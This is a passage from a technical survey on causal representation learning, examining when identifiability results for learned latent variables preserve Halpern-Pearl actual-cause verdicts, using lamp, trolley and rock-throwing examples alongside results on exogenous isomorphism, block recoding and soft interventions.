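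Many identifiability theorems rely on data from the second level. In *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) prove that two hard interventions on each latent variable are enough to recover the latent variables and the latent causal model, even without knowing which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. But unless further assumptions restrict the equations, such data can determine only the graph and the distributions, which are enough to predict the results of experiments but not to settle actual-cause verdicts.

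### A lamp and two coins

Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone presses a button (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Afterwards a lamp is on (Y = 1) or off (Y = 0). A second fair coin, U, is the only other influence on the lamp, and nobody sees the lamp beforehand. Two models fit this story:

- Model A: Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The button toggles the lamp, and U records whether the lamp was on before.
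- Model B: Y = U. The button is disconnected.

| Model | U | Lamp without a press | Lamp with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | off | on |
| A | 1 | on | off |
| B | 0 | off | off |
| B | 1 | on | on |

In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Half the lamps end up on whether an experimenter presses the button in every room or in none. Switching a lamp on or off by hand has no effect on the button in either model. The models therefore give the same probabilities for every observation and every experiment.

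In one room, someone pressed the button and the lamp is on. In model A, U must have been 0, so the lamp would have been off without the press. The press is therefore a but-for cause, which makes it a cause under all three HP definitions. In model B, U must have been 1, so the lamp would have been on anyway. Y is the only other variable, so freezing other variables doesn't change this, and the press is neither a cause nor part of one.

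The two models have exactly the same variables with exactly the same values, so a more precise representation would not help.

Verdicts can stay open even when the button has a visible effect on the lamp. In model A the effect is hidden by a coincidence. The button always affects the lamp, but the two are statistically independent because U is exactly fair. Many methods for learning causal graphs exclude such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph.

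### What experiments can settle

The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the lamp would have been off without the press, given that someone pressed the button and the lamp is on. It is the probability that the press was a but-for cause.

To find its limits, sort the contexts by how the lamp responds:

- with probability f, the lamp is on only if someone presses the button
- with probability o, it is on only if nobody does
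- with probability a, it is on either way
- with probability n, it is off either way

Let p₁ be the probability that the lamp is on when an experimenter presses the button, and p₀ the probability that it is on when the experimenter does not. Then p₁ = a + f and p₀ = a + o. If the decision to press is independent of the lamp's noise, PN = f / p₁.

Experiments give p₁ and p₀ but not f. Subtracting the two equations gives f − o = p₁ − p₀, so f is at least p₁ − p₀. (Bareinboim and colleagues cite this lower bound for f, which they call the probability of necessity and sufficiency.) Also, f cannot exceed p₁, and it cannot exceed 1 − p₀, which equals f + n. Dividing by p₁ gives

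max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

For the two coins, p₁ = p₀ = 1/2, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1. Model B attains the lower bound and model A the upper one, so the experiments do not constrain the verdict.

With p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.4, pressing the button makes the lamp more likely to be on, but PN could still be anywhere from 3/7 to 6/7 (about 43% to 86%).

Experiments do settle the but-for question in extreme cases. If the lamp is never on without a press, then p₀ = 0 and PN = 1. If it is always on without a press, PN = 0. The verdict in the bottle story can also be determined, because the context sets the two throws and the other equations contain no noise. Fixing the inputs of such an equation gives the same result every time, so experiments reveal the equation itself. Observing who threw then gives the context.

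Another response is to question the assumption, standard in causal models, that the imagined world shares the actual world's noise. *Counterfactual Spaces* treats the amount of sharing as a separate modelling choice, ranging from independent worlds to fully synchronised ones. If one tossed the lamp's coin again for the imagined world, the two models would agree that the lamp is off with probability 1/2. But neither would yield an HP verdict, because the HP definitions evaluate the actual events and the intervention in the same context.

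### Matching the noise terms

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give a condition under which two models agree at all three levels. Take two models M and M̂ with the same endogenous variables and a shared causal order, where each equation has its own noise term. The models are exogenously isomorphic if each noise term Uᵢ has a bijection kᵢ, from its values to those of its partner Ûᵢ, that meets two requirements:

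- Recoding the noise terms of M in this way gives them the joint distribution that the noise terms have in M̂.
- F̂ᵢ(v, kᵢ(uᵢ)) = Fᵢ(v, uᵢ) for every setting v of the endogenous variables and almost every uᵢ, meaning that any exceptions have probability zero.

The second requirement is the matching condition from the proof for recoded variables, except that k recodes only the contexts and leaves the variables unchanged. By the same induction through the causal order, every intervention has the same result in M at context u as in M̂ at context k(u). Because the recoding also preserves probabilities, every observational, interventional and counterfactual query has the same answer in both models. Chen and Du prove this for all models without loops.

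HP verdicts therefore carry over as well. If a learned representation also recodes each variable separately, one can apply the two translations together.

In the lamp example, replacing U in model A with V = 1 − U does not change the verdict. V records whether the lamp was off before, and the equation becomes Y = X xor ¬V. If someone pressed the button and the lamp is on, then V = 1, and without the press the lamp would have been off, as in model A.

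Getting from model A to model B takes a different change, which replaces U with Û = X xor U. Û equals U when X = 0 and the opposite of U when X = 1, so the recoding depends on X, the other variable in the equation. Since U is a fair coin, Û is also a fair coin and is independent of X, which is why no experiment reveals the change. But Û is the lamp's state after the decision about the button. To work out what would have happened without the press, we therefore hold the lamp's earlier state fixed in model A and its final state fixed in model B.

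The same thing can happen in any model with independent noise terms. The parents of a variable are the endogenous variables in its equation. For each setting v of the parents, let τᵥ be an invertible recoding of the noise that leaves its distribution unchanged, and define a new equation by

F̂(v, τᵥ(u)) = F(v, u)

If an experimenter sets the parents to v, the variable has the same distribution under both equations. But a but-for question changes the parents from v to v′ in one particular case. The new model keeps the noise at τᵥ(u), but would need τᵥ′(u) to reproduce the old model's answer. The answers always agree if τ is the same for all settings of the parents, but can differ if τ varies with them.

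Exogenous isomorphism does not require recovering the noise itself. Chen and Du compare this to how people can answer "what if" questions without fully understanding the underlying physics. Any scale for the noise works, as long as it does not change with the parents.

### Bijective and monotone equations

One way to determine the context is to assume that the model is bijective, which means that for every setting of a variable's parents, each value of the variable comes from exactly one noise value. Anyone who knows the equations and observes all the endogenous variables can then work out the noise values. But the equations may still be unknown, and two bijective models can give different actual-cause verdicts, as Models A and B do.

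Monotonicity removes this remaining freedom by requiring the variable either to rise with its noise term for all values of its parents or to fall with it for all of them. Model A violates monotonicity because the lamp's final state rises with U when nobody presses the button and falls with U when someone does.

A trolley brakes on a floor. On a dry floor, its stopping distance has a normal distribution with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. On a wet floor, the mean is 15 metres and the standard deviation is 4 metres. One day the floor is wet, and the trolley crosses a line 10 metres from where it started braking and stops at 13 metres. Was the wet floor a but-for cause of the trolley crossing the line?

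Thirteen metres is half a standard deviation below the wet-floor average. Under monotonicity, the trolley keeps its rank, so on a dry floor it would also have stopped half a standard deviation below average, after 9 metres, and the wet floor was a but-for cause. But if the noise is some property of the tyres that shortens the stop on wet floors and lengthens it on dry ones, the trolley would have stopped half a standard deviation above the dry-floor average, after 11 metres, and would have crossed the line anyway. Both models predict the same distribution of stopping distances on each kind of floor.

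Chen and Du prove that monotonicity, a known causal order, independent noise terms and the distribution of the observations together determine the model up to exogenous isomorphism. The distribution must have a strictly positive density, but no experiments are needed. The result also covers variables that are vectors, if one can order their components so that each depends only on its own noise and the noise of earlier components.

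The result suits continuous variables much better than the yes-or-no variables common in HP models. If Y and its noise are both binary, a bijective and monotone equation must be Y = U or Y = ¬U, so no other variable can affect Y. A weaker assumption is that pressing the button never turns off a lamp that would otherwise be on. Then o = 0 and PN is exactly (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, which is 3/7 when p₁ = 0.7 and p₀ = 0.4. This determines how often the press is a but-for cause, but not whether it was one in a given room.

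Chen and Du also tested what happens when an assumption fails. They trained four kinds of neural causal model on observations alone and compared the models' counterfactual predictions with the true answers. The table shows the root-mean-square error across 50 synthetic systems of three to eight variables.

| How the model builds in monotonicity | All assumptions met | Causal order reversed | Dependent noise allowed | Monotone structure dropped |
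|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and scales each noise component | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Multiplies the noise by a triangular matrix | 0.47 | 11.24 | 0.62 | not tested |
| Chains several monotone maps | 0.37 | 2.64 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| Solves a differential equation | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Every violation raised the average error, which fits the theory, but the evidence is uneven. For the three largest averages, the 95% interval is wider than the average itself, and allowing dependent noise had only a small effect on the differential-equation model's error. The error also stays well above zero when all the assumptions hold, because the theorem concerns the exact distribution of the observations, which a trained model only approximates. An error of this size could reverse a verdict when the outcome is close to a threshold.

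### Equations that change direction

Physical contact often violates monotonicity, because the same small push can move an object in opposite directions depending on where a robot is touching it. In *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) ask what can replace the assumption in such cases.

They first show that invertible equations are not enough, using a continuous version of the lamp example. X and the noise term U are independent standard Gaussians. In the first model Y = sgn(X)·U, where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. In the second, Y = U. Because U is symmetric around zero, both models give the same distribution of observations. Suppose X = 1 and Y = 2. If X had been −1, Y would have been −2 in the first model and 2 in the second. So X = 1 is a but-for cause of Y being positive in the first model but not in the second.

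Tan and colleagues then prove that two invertible models with the same causal order and the same distribution of observations are exogenously isomorphic exactly when the translation between their noise terms does not depend on earlier variables. The direction of an equation may flip from one situation to another, as long as it flips in the same situations in both models.

This is a precise test for comparing two given models, but we cannot confirm from data that a model passes it against all its rivals. Tan and colleagues define their class of models by requiring a suitable translation to every model that has the same order and fits the observations equally well. Taken literally, this requirement excludes any model with at least two variables and independent, continuous noise, because reversing the ranks of a later variable's noise for half the values of an earlier variable always produces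 a rival with no suitable translation. The definition therefore needs a further assumption that excludes such rivals.

Dividing a process into monotone phases does not avoid the problem either. Tan and colleagues give the example of a contact that sticks or slips depending on a hidden micro-state. The equation is monotone within each phase, but one would still need to know whether a different action would have changed the phase.

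The paper's learning method, CausalInverter, includes a component that selects the direction of each equation in each situation. On synthetic systems with abrupt flips, the method's mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a monotone model, and it identified the right direction about 98% of the time. The theorem does not explain how the method can identify the direction from observations. In the Gaussian example, both directions fit the observations equally well, so success would have to come from the method's built-in biases.

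Tests on a simulated robot opening a door come closer to actual-cause verdicts, because the models must predict whether the door would have opened if the robot had acted differently. Over three random seeds, CausalInverter was right about 96% of the time, compared with 71% for a conditional-flow model and 55% for a Transformer. The conditional-flow model predicted the door's angle more accurately on average, but it gave worse verdicts than CausalInverter because its predictions fell on the wrong side of the success threshold more often. On a pushing task with few changes of direction, CausalInverter was right only 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

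### The same case before and after

Changing only the button's state and comparing the same lamp before and after would distinguish the two lamp models, because the lamp would switch only in model A. An ordinary experiment doesn't reveal this difference because it compares different lamps.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* uses this kind of data to recover equations as well as variables. Each training example is a pair of images, from before and after a random intervention on at most one variable. The intervened variable gets a new value that does not depend on its causes, and the other noise terms stay the same. Nobody labels which variable changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) describes such pairs as counterfactual views, which fits because each pair shows two outcomes for the same noise.

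The proof compares two models that produce the same distribution of image pairs. Each intervention changes only one noise term, which leaves a recognisable pattern, so the interventions in the two models can be paired up. A new value that is independent of the old state in one model must also be independent of it in the other, so no learned variable can mix several true ones. Once only elementwise recodings are left, the equations must match too, and the noise terms correspond one by one, as exogenous isomorphism requires.

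The tests on image data included a simulated robot arm that presses touch-sensitive lights, some of which affect others. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated variables, the method scored 0.97 on the lights and recovered the correct causal graph. A comparable method that assumed independent variables scored 0.34 and got five edges wrong. On synthetic systems, the method worked reliably up to about ten variables.

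The pairs are hard to get. A lamp usually stays as it was while someone reaches for the button, but a patient who has died cannot then be given the drug, and according to the paper, real sequences of images probably don't keep the noise exactly fixed. The theorem also covers only real-valued variables, and the method had difficulty separating the simulated lights when they had discrete states instead of continuous brightness.

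## Mixing inside blocks of variables

Even if two models have matching equations and contexts, the learned variables may be correct only as a group, not individually, as when a robot's position is stored on a warped grid. No verdict changes if the whole group is one variable in the causal model, with many possible values. But if each coordinate is a variable that can be held fixed separately, a different grid can change the verdicts on both Suzy and Billy.

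### Results that recover only blocks

Independent subspace analysis assumes that the observations are x = Ae, where A is an unknown matrix and e is a list of hidden variables. These variables fall into groups that are independent of each other, though variables in the same group may be dependent. According to *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, one can recover the groups only up to their order and an invertible transformation within each. Whitening the data first means transforming them linearly so that the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. According to *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, this leaves only reorderings of the groups and orthogonal transformations within them (rotations and reflections). Independence between groups can't exclude these, because rotating the axes inside a group leaves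 the groups independent.

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves a similar result for nonlinear generators. Groups of dependent variables can be recovered up to the order of the groups and an invertible map within each group.

Independent groups are an awkward fit for causal models, because a cause and its effect are usually dependent. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, avoid this assumption by restricting the generator instead. They require the image to be a sum of separate images, one for each block:

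g(Z) = g₁(Z[B₁]) + … + g_K(Z[B_K])

In their example, two balls move in a plane, and each ball's two coordinates form a block. A learned model that reconstructs the images perfectly with a decoder of the same additive form separates the balls, but it may describe each ball's position in a different coordinate system from the original. The theorem allows the balls' positions to be dependent and needs no interventions, but each block's part of the generator must be sufficiently nonlinear.

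The result doesn't cover discrete latent variables, which are the usual kind in HP models. It also excludes images with two indistinguishable objects, since swapping them would leave the image unchanged. Many object-centric models used in practice also fall outside the result because they use normalised masks to assign pixels to objects, which makes them non-additive.

Stronger assumptions can make the blocks smaller. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, study time series with several layers of hidden variables, such as seasonal, monthly and daily influences on the weather. With L layers, they use 2L + 1 consecutive observations to recover all the layers together as one block. With further assumptions about sparsity and how the variables change over time, they separate the layers, and then the variables within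 each layer.

Blocks also appear in tools for studying neural networks, and Zaghw and colleagues give three examples. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activations as a longer list of features that are mostly zero, can split one concept across several features. Block-sparse featurizers are designed to learn groups of directions, and the visual concepts they find typically have two to four dimensions. Object-centric models store each object in a "slot", a list of numbers. People already edit such groups to steer a model's behaviour, so it matters whether the same edit means the same thing in another representation.

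### A block as one variable

Suppose we treat each block as a single variable whose value is the list of its coordinates, such as the pair (3, 5) for a robot's position. An inner recoding Ψₖ is an invertible change of this variable's values, so it is an elementwise recoding. The earlier proof applies with Ψₖ in place of hᵢ, and all HP verdicts carry over if the equations match.

Some groups of variables can't be treated this way. In the bottle story, suppose we put Suzy's throw (ST) and the shattering (BS) in a block and leave the two hits outside. The hits depend on the throw and the shattering depends on the hits, so the model now has a loop between the block and the hits. To rule out such loops, Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, require that nothing outside a block is both an effect of one of its members and a cause of another.

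In practice a concept may keep only some of the information in its block. Xia and Bareinboim describe a study of food and body mass in which carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P form one block, and the concept is calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Five units of carbohydrate alone and five units of protein alone both give 20, so this recoding merges values. As with the pumps, verdicts carry over if the equations and the outcome depend only on the calories. A question about carbohydrates alone has no equivalent in the model with calories.

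*Abstracting Causal Models* introduced constructive abstractions for this kind of grouping. A constructive abstraction divides the detailed variables into blocks, possibly with some left over, and computes each high-level variable from one block. Intervening on a block in the detailed model, running the equations and then computing the high-level variables must also give the same result as intervening on the corresponding variable in the high-level model.

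Zaghw and colleagues ask which changes of representation preserve such abstractions. Let L be the model of the learned coordinates and H the model of the concepts. They consider an invertible transformation T of the coordinates and update the correspondence between blocks and concepts to match. Their theorem says that T is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if

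T = σ ∘ D,

where D recodes each block separately and σ reorders coordinates with matching ranges of values.

One direction of the proof resembles the argument for recodings. An intervention that sets a whole block to a constant in the old coordinates also does so in the new ones. To compute a concept from the new block, one undoes σ and D and then uses the old formula.

The argument for the other direction uses an abstraction that discards nothing, in which each "concept" is the complete value of a block. If T preserves this abstraction, the complete value of each old block must be computable from a single new block. Since T is invertible, this computation must be invertible too, so T can only recode the blocks separately and move their coordinates around.

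The theorem is about what is guaranteed for every abstraction, and a particular one may survive a transformation outside this class. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two blocks, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, where the concepts are X₁ xor X₂ and X₃ xor X₄. Replace X₁ with X₁ xor X₃, and X₂ with X₂ xor X₃. This mixes the blocks, but

(X₁ xor X₃) xor (X₂ xor X₃) = X₁ xor X₂,

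so X₃ cancels out and the first concept is still computable from the first block.

If two representations differ only by a transformation in the class, both lead to the same concept model H, so any HP verdict calculated in H is the same for both. This follows from the theorem, although the theorem doesn't mention actual causes. The detailed model L may still give a different verdict from H, because in L one can freeze a single coordinate of a block, whereas in H one can freeze only a whole concept. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes changing only some of a block's variables as a partial intervention on the high-level variable, and such an intervention need not correspond to anything in the high-level model. In the voting example in *Abstracting Causal Models*, a model that records only the total vote of each group of 33 voters has no clear equivalent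 of changing one person's vote.

The theorem also assumes deterministic models, with stochastic ones left for future work. A block model can fit noisy observations perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a cancer treatment consists of two doses, and wealthier patients are more likely to take them and to benefit from them. Merging the doses into one variable gives a model that fits the observations, including the 85% recovery rate among people who took both. The model also predicts that 85% would recover if everyone had to take both, but the true figure is 50%.

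### Transferring an edit between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a small experiment on synthetic data. Each observation is a list of ten numbers generated from two pairs of factors, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). The generator is a sum of two nonlinear functions, one for each pair. The concepts are s₁ and s₂, while u₁ and u₂ are details that the concept model leaves out.

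They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on these data. Each had two blocks of two coordinates and an additive decoder. They kept only models whose normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.01, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always guessing the average. The reference model and four of the others passed. The remaining six had errors of about 0.1.

The researchers used labelled examples to identify which block of the reference model stored which concept. To set s₁ to a new value, they moved the first block to the nearest point with that value and left the second block unchanged. They then translated the edited block into each of the four recipient models, using maps fitted to pairs of codes for the same observations. They decoded the result and compared it with the observation that the true generator would have produced if only s₁ had changed. They did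 the same for s₂.

The error was at most 0.012 in each of the four recipients, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. Much of this was probably reconstruction error, which was nearly 0.008 in the recipients even without an edit. The edits therefore transferred well between the models that had learned the data, but more than half of the extra models had not learned it.

The experiment was also favourable to the method because the decoders had the same additive form as the generator and the researchers had labels for the concepts. More importantly for actual causation, all four factors were independent, so neither concept affected the other. The experiment tested whether editing a block has the same effect on the output in different models. It didn't test cases like the bottle story, where the verdict depends on holding one event fixed while another changes.

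### Bundling the two hits

Treating a block as one variable makes its verdicts stable, but they may be different from the verdicts one would get with separate variables. Suppose a system can't separate SH from BH and stores them as one variable H, whose value is the pair (SH, BH). The equations become

- H = (ST, BT ∧ ¬ST)
- BS = 0 if H = (0, 0), and BS = 1 otherwise

When both children throw, H = (1, 0), meaning Suzy's rock hits and Billy's doesn't. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits, so H becomes (0, 1) and the bottle still shatters. It also shatters if we freeze H at its actual value, because that value includes Suzy's hit. We would need to freeze the second entry and let the first change, but we can't do that because H is one variable. So Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself.

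If neither child throws, H = (0, 0) and the bottle stays whole. Billy's throw is not a cause by itself either, since H stays at (1, 0) without it. The two throws together are therefore a cause, and each is part of it. Every invertible recoding of H gives the same verdicts, but the model no longer captures the difference between Suzy and Billy, which was the purpose of SH and BH.

The verdict on Billy also changes under the two looser definitions, the original and the updated. Before the variables were bundled, resetting BH to 0 ruled out his throw as a cause. With the bundled variable, one can only reset all of H to (1, 0), which shatters the bottle even if Suzy doesn't throw. Billy's throw therefore passes the sufficiency condition and becomes a full cause, while Suzy's throw remains a cause, under both definitions.

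### Recoding the two hits

One might try to get the old verdicts back by splitting the block into two variables again. But a block-identifiability theorem doesn't say which two. Suppose the system chooses

Q = SH and P = SH xor BH.

This loses nothing, since SH = Q and BH = P xor Q. If Suzy's rock hits, Billy's doesn't hit the intact bottle, so P = 1. If hers misses, P is 1 exactly when Billy throws. This gives the following model:

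| Original variable | Original equation | Learned variable | Learned equation | Actual learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH | SH = ST | Q | Q = ST | 1 |
| BH | BH = BT ∧ ¬SH | P | P = Q ∨ BT | 1 |
| BS | BS = SH ∨ BH | BS | BS = P ∨ Q | 1 |

The graph is the same as before, with P in place of BH. But if Suzy doesn't throw, Q = 0 and P = 1, so the bottle shatters. Freezing either Q or P at its actual value, 1, also guarantees that it shatters, so Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself. If neither child throws, Q and P are both 0 and the bottle stays whole, so the two throws together are a cause, as in the bundled model.

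The original witness depended on Billy's rock not hitting. In the new coordinates, this fact is P = Q, a relation between two variables rather than the value of either. Without an intervention, P just indicates whether some rock hit the bottle. Holding P fixed while removing Suzy's hit therefore means supposing that Billy's rock hit instead.

The change even affects the verdict on a variable that the system recovered perfectly. Q is the same as SH and has the same equation, but SH = 1 is a cause of the shattering in the original model, while Q = 1 is only part of a cause. The verdict also depends on the other coordinates, so checking only the candidate cause's variable is not enough.

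Two binary variables can be recoded in 24 ways. If we ignore the order of the variables and the choice of labels 0 and 1, this leaves three different ways to describe the two hits, each using two of the variables SH, BH and P.

| Variables for the two hits | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| SH and BH, with the original equations | cause | neither |
| SH and P | part of a cause | part of a cause |
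| BH and P, with P = ST ∨ BH | cause | neither |
| BH and P, with P = ST ∨ BT | part of a cause | part of a cause |

The last two rows have the same variables but different equations for P. In both, BH = BT ∧ ¬ST and BS = P ∨ BH. The two equations for P give the same result for every combination of throws, so experiments on the throws can't distinguish them. Experiments that set the whole block can't distinguish them either. Their results differ only if someone sets BH alone. With the first equation, freezing BH at 0 and removing Suzy's throw gives P = 0, so the bottle stays whole. With the second, P is still 1 because Billy throws.

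With SH and P, the equations inside the block don't affect the verdict. Both variables are actually 1, and both must be 0 for the bottle to stay whole, so holding either one at 1 keeps the bottle shattered. If neither is held fixed, only the but-for test remains, and Suzy's throw fails it.

### Witnesses made of whole blocks

Some causal claims hold whatever coordinates a block has. Suppose the candidate cause X and the outcome φ both lie outside the blocks, and that the models agree about each block as a whole. This means that whenever the variables outside a block have the same values in both models, the block's value in one is the recoding Ψₖ of its value in the other, and every variable outside responds to the block in the same way. The equations inside the blocks may differ. Then:

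*If X satisfies AC2 with a witness that freezes either all or none of each block's coordinates, X satisfies AC2 under every inner recoding.*

To see why, we can first replace each block with a single variable whose equation gives the value that the block's inner equations would jointly produce. This doesn't change the result of an intervention that sets or freezes only whole blocks and variables outside them, because such an intervention overrides either all of a block's inner equations or none of them.

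The block models of the two representations differ only by the elementwise recodings Ψₖ of the block variables, so by the earlier proof, a witness in one model translates into a witness in the other.

A witness that holds no variables fixed always meets the condition. A but-for cause outside the blocks therefore remains a cause however the variables inside the blocks are recoded. This will be useful when the candidate cause is an AI agent's logged action.

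When SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits) share a block, Suzy's throw has no whole-block witness. Without her throw, the bottle still shatters, because freezing the whole block keeps SH at its actual value and freezing none of it lets Billy's rock hit. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that mixing inside the block leaves the verdict unchanged, and the previous table shows that the verdict does vary.

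Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and a model describes the force with which each rock strikes the intact bottle. Each rock has its own block of two variables, S = (S₁, S₂) for Suzy's and R = (R₁, R₂) for Billy's. The bottle shatters if either force is strong enough. Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's never strikes the intact bottle and R = (0, 0). If we freeze both components of R at this value and remove Suzy's throw, nothing strikes the bottle and it stays whole. Another representation may use rotated or warped axes for R, which can give zero force different coordinates, but freezing both of them has the same effect, so Suzy's throw is a cause in every such representation.

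If all four components were in one block, a learned representation could replace Billy's force R with the total force T = S + R, where S is Suzy's force. Since R is actually zero, T equals Suzy's force. If we freeze T at that value and remove Suzy's throw, S becomes zero, so R = T − S becomes as strong as Suzy's force was. Freezing T therefore supposes that Billy's rock strikes the bottle, as freezing P did. Knowing that a method separates blocks helps with this verdict only if the method puts the two rocks in different blocks. Additive decoders are promising because they tend to give each object its own block.

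The rule also works in one direction only, since an X with no witness in one coordinate system may still have one in another. In the model with P and Q, for example, Suzy's throw has no witness, but recoding P and Q as SH and BH gives it one.

Recoding can't create a witness if changing X leaves every block at its actual value, whatever whole blocks and outside variables one freezes. Freezing part of a block then has no effect, because its coordinates already have their actual values. For example, if only Billy's throw changes, Suzy's rock still hits and Billy's still doesn't, so his throw fails AC2 in every coordinate system. The throw can still be part of a larger cause, as it is in the model with P and Q.

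For the original and updated definitions, the rule covers witnesses whose frozen variables keep their actual values, since these satisfy the sufficiency conditions automatically. It doesn't cover witnesses that set frozen variables to other values, even if they involve only whole blocks. The sufficiency conditions must hold when any subset of the remaining variables is reset, including part of a block, so splitting a block creates more subsets to check. This is why, under these definitions, Billy's throw is a cause in the bundled model but not in the original model.

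### Causes that need more than one event

If X is a single variable, a whole-block witness is enough to show that X is a cause under every inner recoding. AC1 holds in both models because the same events happened, and AC3 holds for any single variable.

A conjunction can satisfy AC2 in every representation but be a cause in only some of them. In every representation, the bottle stays whole if neither Suzy nor Billy throws, so the two throws together satisfy AC2 without holding any other variable fixed. In the model with P and Q, neither throw satisfies AC2 alone, so the conjunction meets the minimality condition, AC3, and is a cause. In the model with SH and BH, Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 alone, so the conjunction fails AC3 and is not a cause.

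The recoding affected a smaller set's witness, which froze only part of a block, but not the conjunction's own witness. So to guarantee that a conjunction is a cause in every coordinate system, we need to know that it has a whole-block witness and that none of its smaller subsets has a witness of any kind in any coordinate system.

The second requirement is easy to check if no block lies on a path from the candidate causes to the outcome. A block that the candidate causes don't affect keeps its actual value when they change, so freezing part of it has no effect. Freezing part of a block that doesn't affect the outcome can't change the outcome either. Only whole-block witnesses matter here, and the rule preserves those. For example, if a fire depends directly on lightning and a match, how a system stores the fire engine's position doesn't affect whether the lightning and the match are jointly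 a cause of the fire.

Even when minimality is undetermined, if a set of events has a whole-block witness, then in every coordinate system at least one of its subsets is a cause. One can find such a subset by removing events until no smaller subset satisfies AC2. For the two throws, the only candidates are Suzy's throw alone and both throws together, because Billy's throw alone never satisfies AC2. So Suzy's throw is at least part of a cause in every coordinate system, while Billy's is part of a cause only in some.

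## Mixing a variable with its causes

In the recoded bottle model, the system replaced BH with P = SH xor BH, a mixture of BH and one of its causes from the same block. A method can be unable to rule out such a mixture even if it recovers the whole causal graph, with a separate coordinate for every variable. This happens when the training data come from interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes but don't cut it off from them.

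### Soft interventions and surrounding parents

Soft interventions change a variable's equation but leave some of its causes' influence in place. They are often more realistic than hard interventions. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference in genomics. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm, where the angles available to one joint may still depend on the other joints after an intervention.

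Their method helps explain how causes get mixed in by comparing the score before and after an intervention. The score is the gradient of the log probability density. A soft intervention on one variable alters an equation that involves the variable and all its parents, so the score can change in all their coordinates, and the change identifies a group of variables rather than a single one. Two different hard interventions on the same variable give scores that differ only in that variable's coordinate, because neither new equation involves the parents.

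Often only the surrounding parents can be mixed in, meaning the parents that also directly affect everything the variable directly affects.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, take this condition from work by Varici and co-authors and explain it with the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃. Suppose the learned version of Z₂ were a mixture of Z₁ and Z₂. The learned Z₃ could then depend on Z₁ and Z₂ only through that mixture. This generally can't work in every environment, because how Z₃ depends on Z₂ changes between environments. If Z₁ also affected Z₃ directly, the learned equation for Z₃ could use Z₁ to undo the mixing.

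Z₃ has no effects of its own, so its coordinate can include Z₂. Jin and Syrgkanis replace Z₃ with Z₂ + Z₃ and adjust its equation, and the new model fits every environment as well as the old one. A hard intervention on Z₃ would rule out the new model. It would make Z₃ independent of Z₂, but Z₂ + Z₃ would still depend on Z₂, so the intervention can't be a hard intervention on Z₂ + Z₃.

A surrounding parent must be a parent of the variable as well as share its effects, because the proof below requires mixing to go in one direction, from causes into effects. A definition in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* compares only the sets of children, which would let two variables with the same effects mix with each other.

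### How much the data can rule out

The weakest guarantee comes from one soft intervention on each variable, with a linear generator and no restriction on the latent equations. Varici and colleagues prove that each learned coordinate is then a linear function of the true variable and its ancestors, which include indirect causes. The graph is known only up to its transitive closure, which shows which variables are upstream of others but not which links are direct. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes* describes these results as mixing with parents, which is narrower. If the latent equations are sufficiently nonlinear, the same data determine the graph exactly and leave only mixing with surrounding parents. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici and Acartürk, 2023) had already shown that models built from two-layer neural networks are nonlinear enough to recover the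 graph. With one hard intervention per variable, no mixing remains.

Recovering latent variables takes more varied data when their equations are linear. Jin and Syrgkanis recover the exact graph, and the variables up to mixing with their surrounding parents, from at least as many environments as there are variables. The strengths of the causal links must vary enough across environments, and the noise terms must have different distributions, with at most one Gaussian. Each environment may change every equation at once. If each intervention changes only one equation, the number of interventions needed can grow with the square of the number of variables.

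Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that this mixing can't be reduced further under these assumptions. For every model that meets them, there is another that fits equally well and in which each variable's coordinate depends on all of that variable's surrounding parents. They prove the same for nonlinear models with groups of soft interventions on each variable, even assuming faithfulness.

The ambiguity also appeared in the experiments. The algorithm recovered the correct graph for about 80% of randomly generated linear models with five to ten variables, although performance depended heavily on one threshold. In the five-variable models, it accurately recovered most variables that had no surrounding parents. For variables with surrounding parents, the learned coordinate was usually far from the variable itself but close to some mixture of the variable and those parents.

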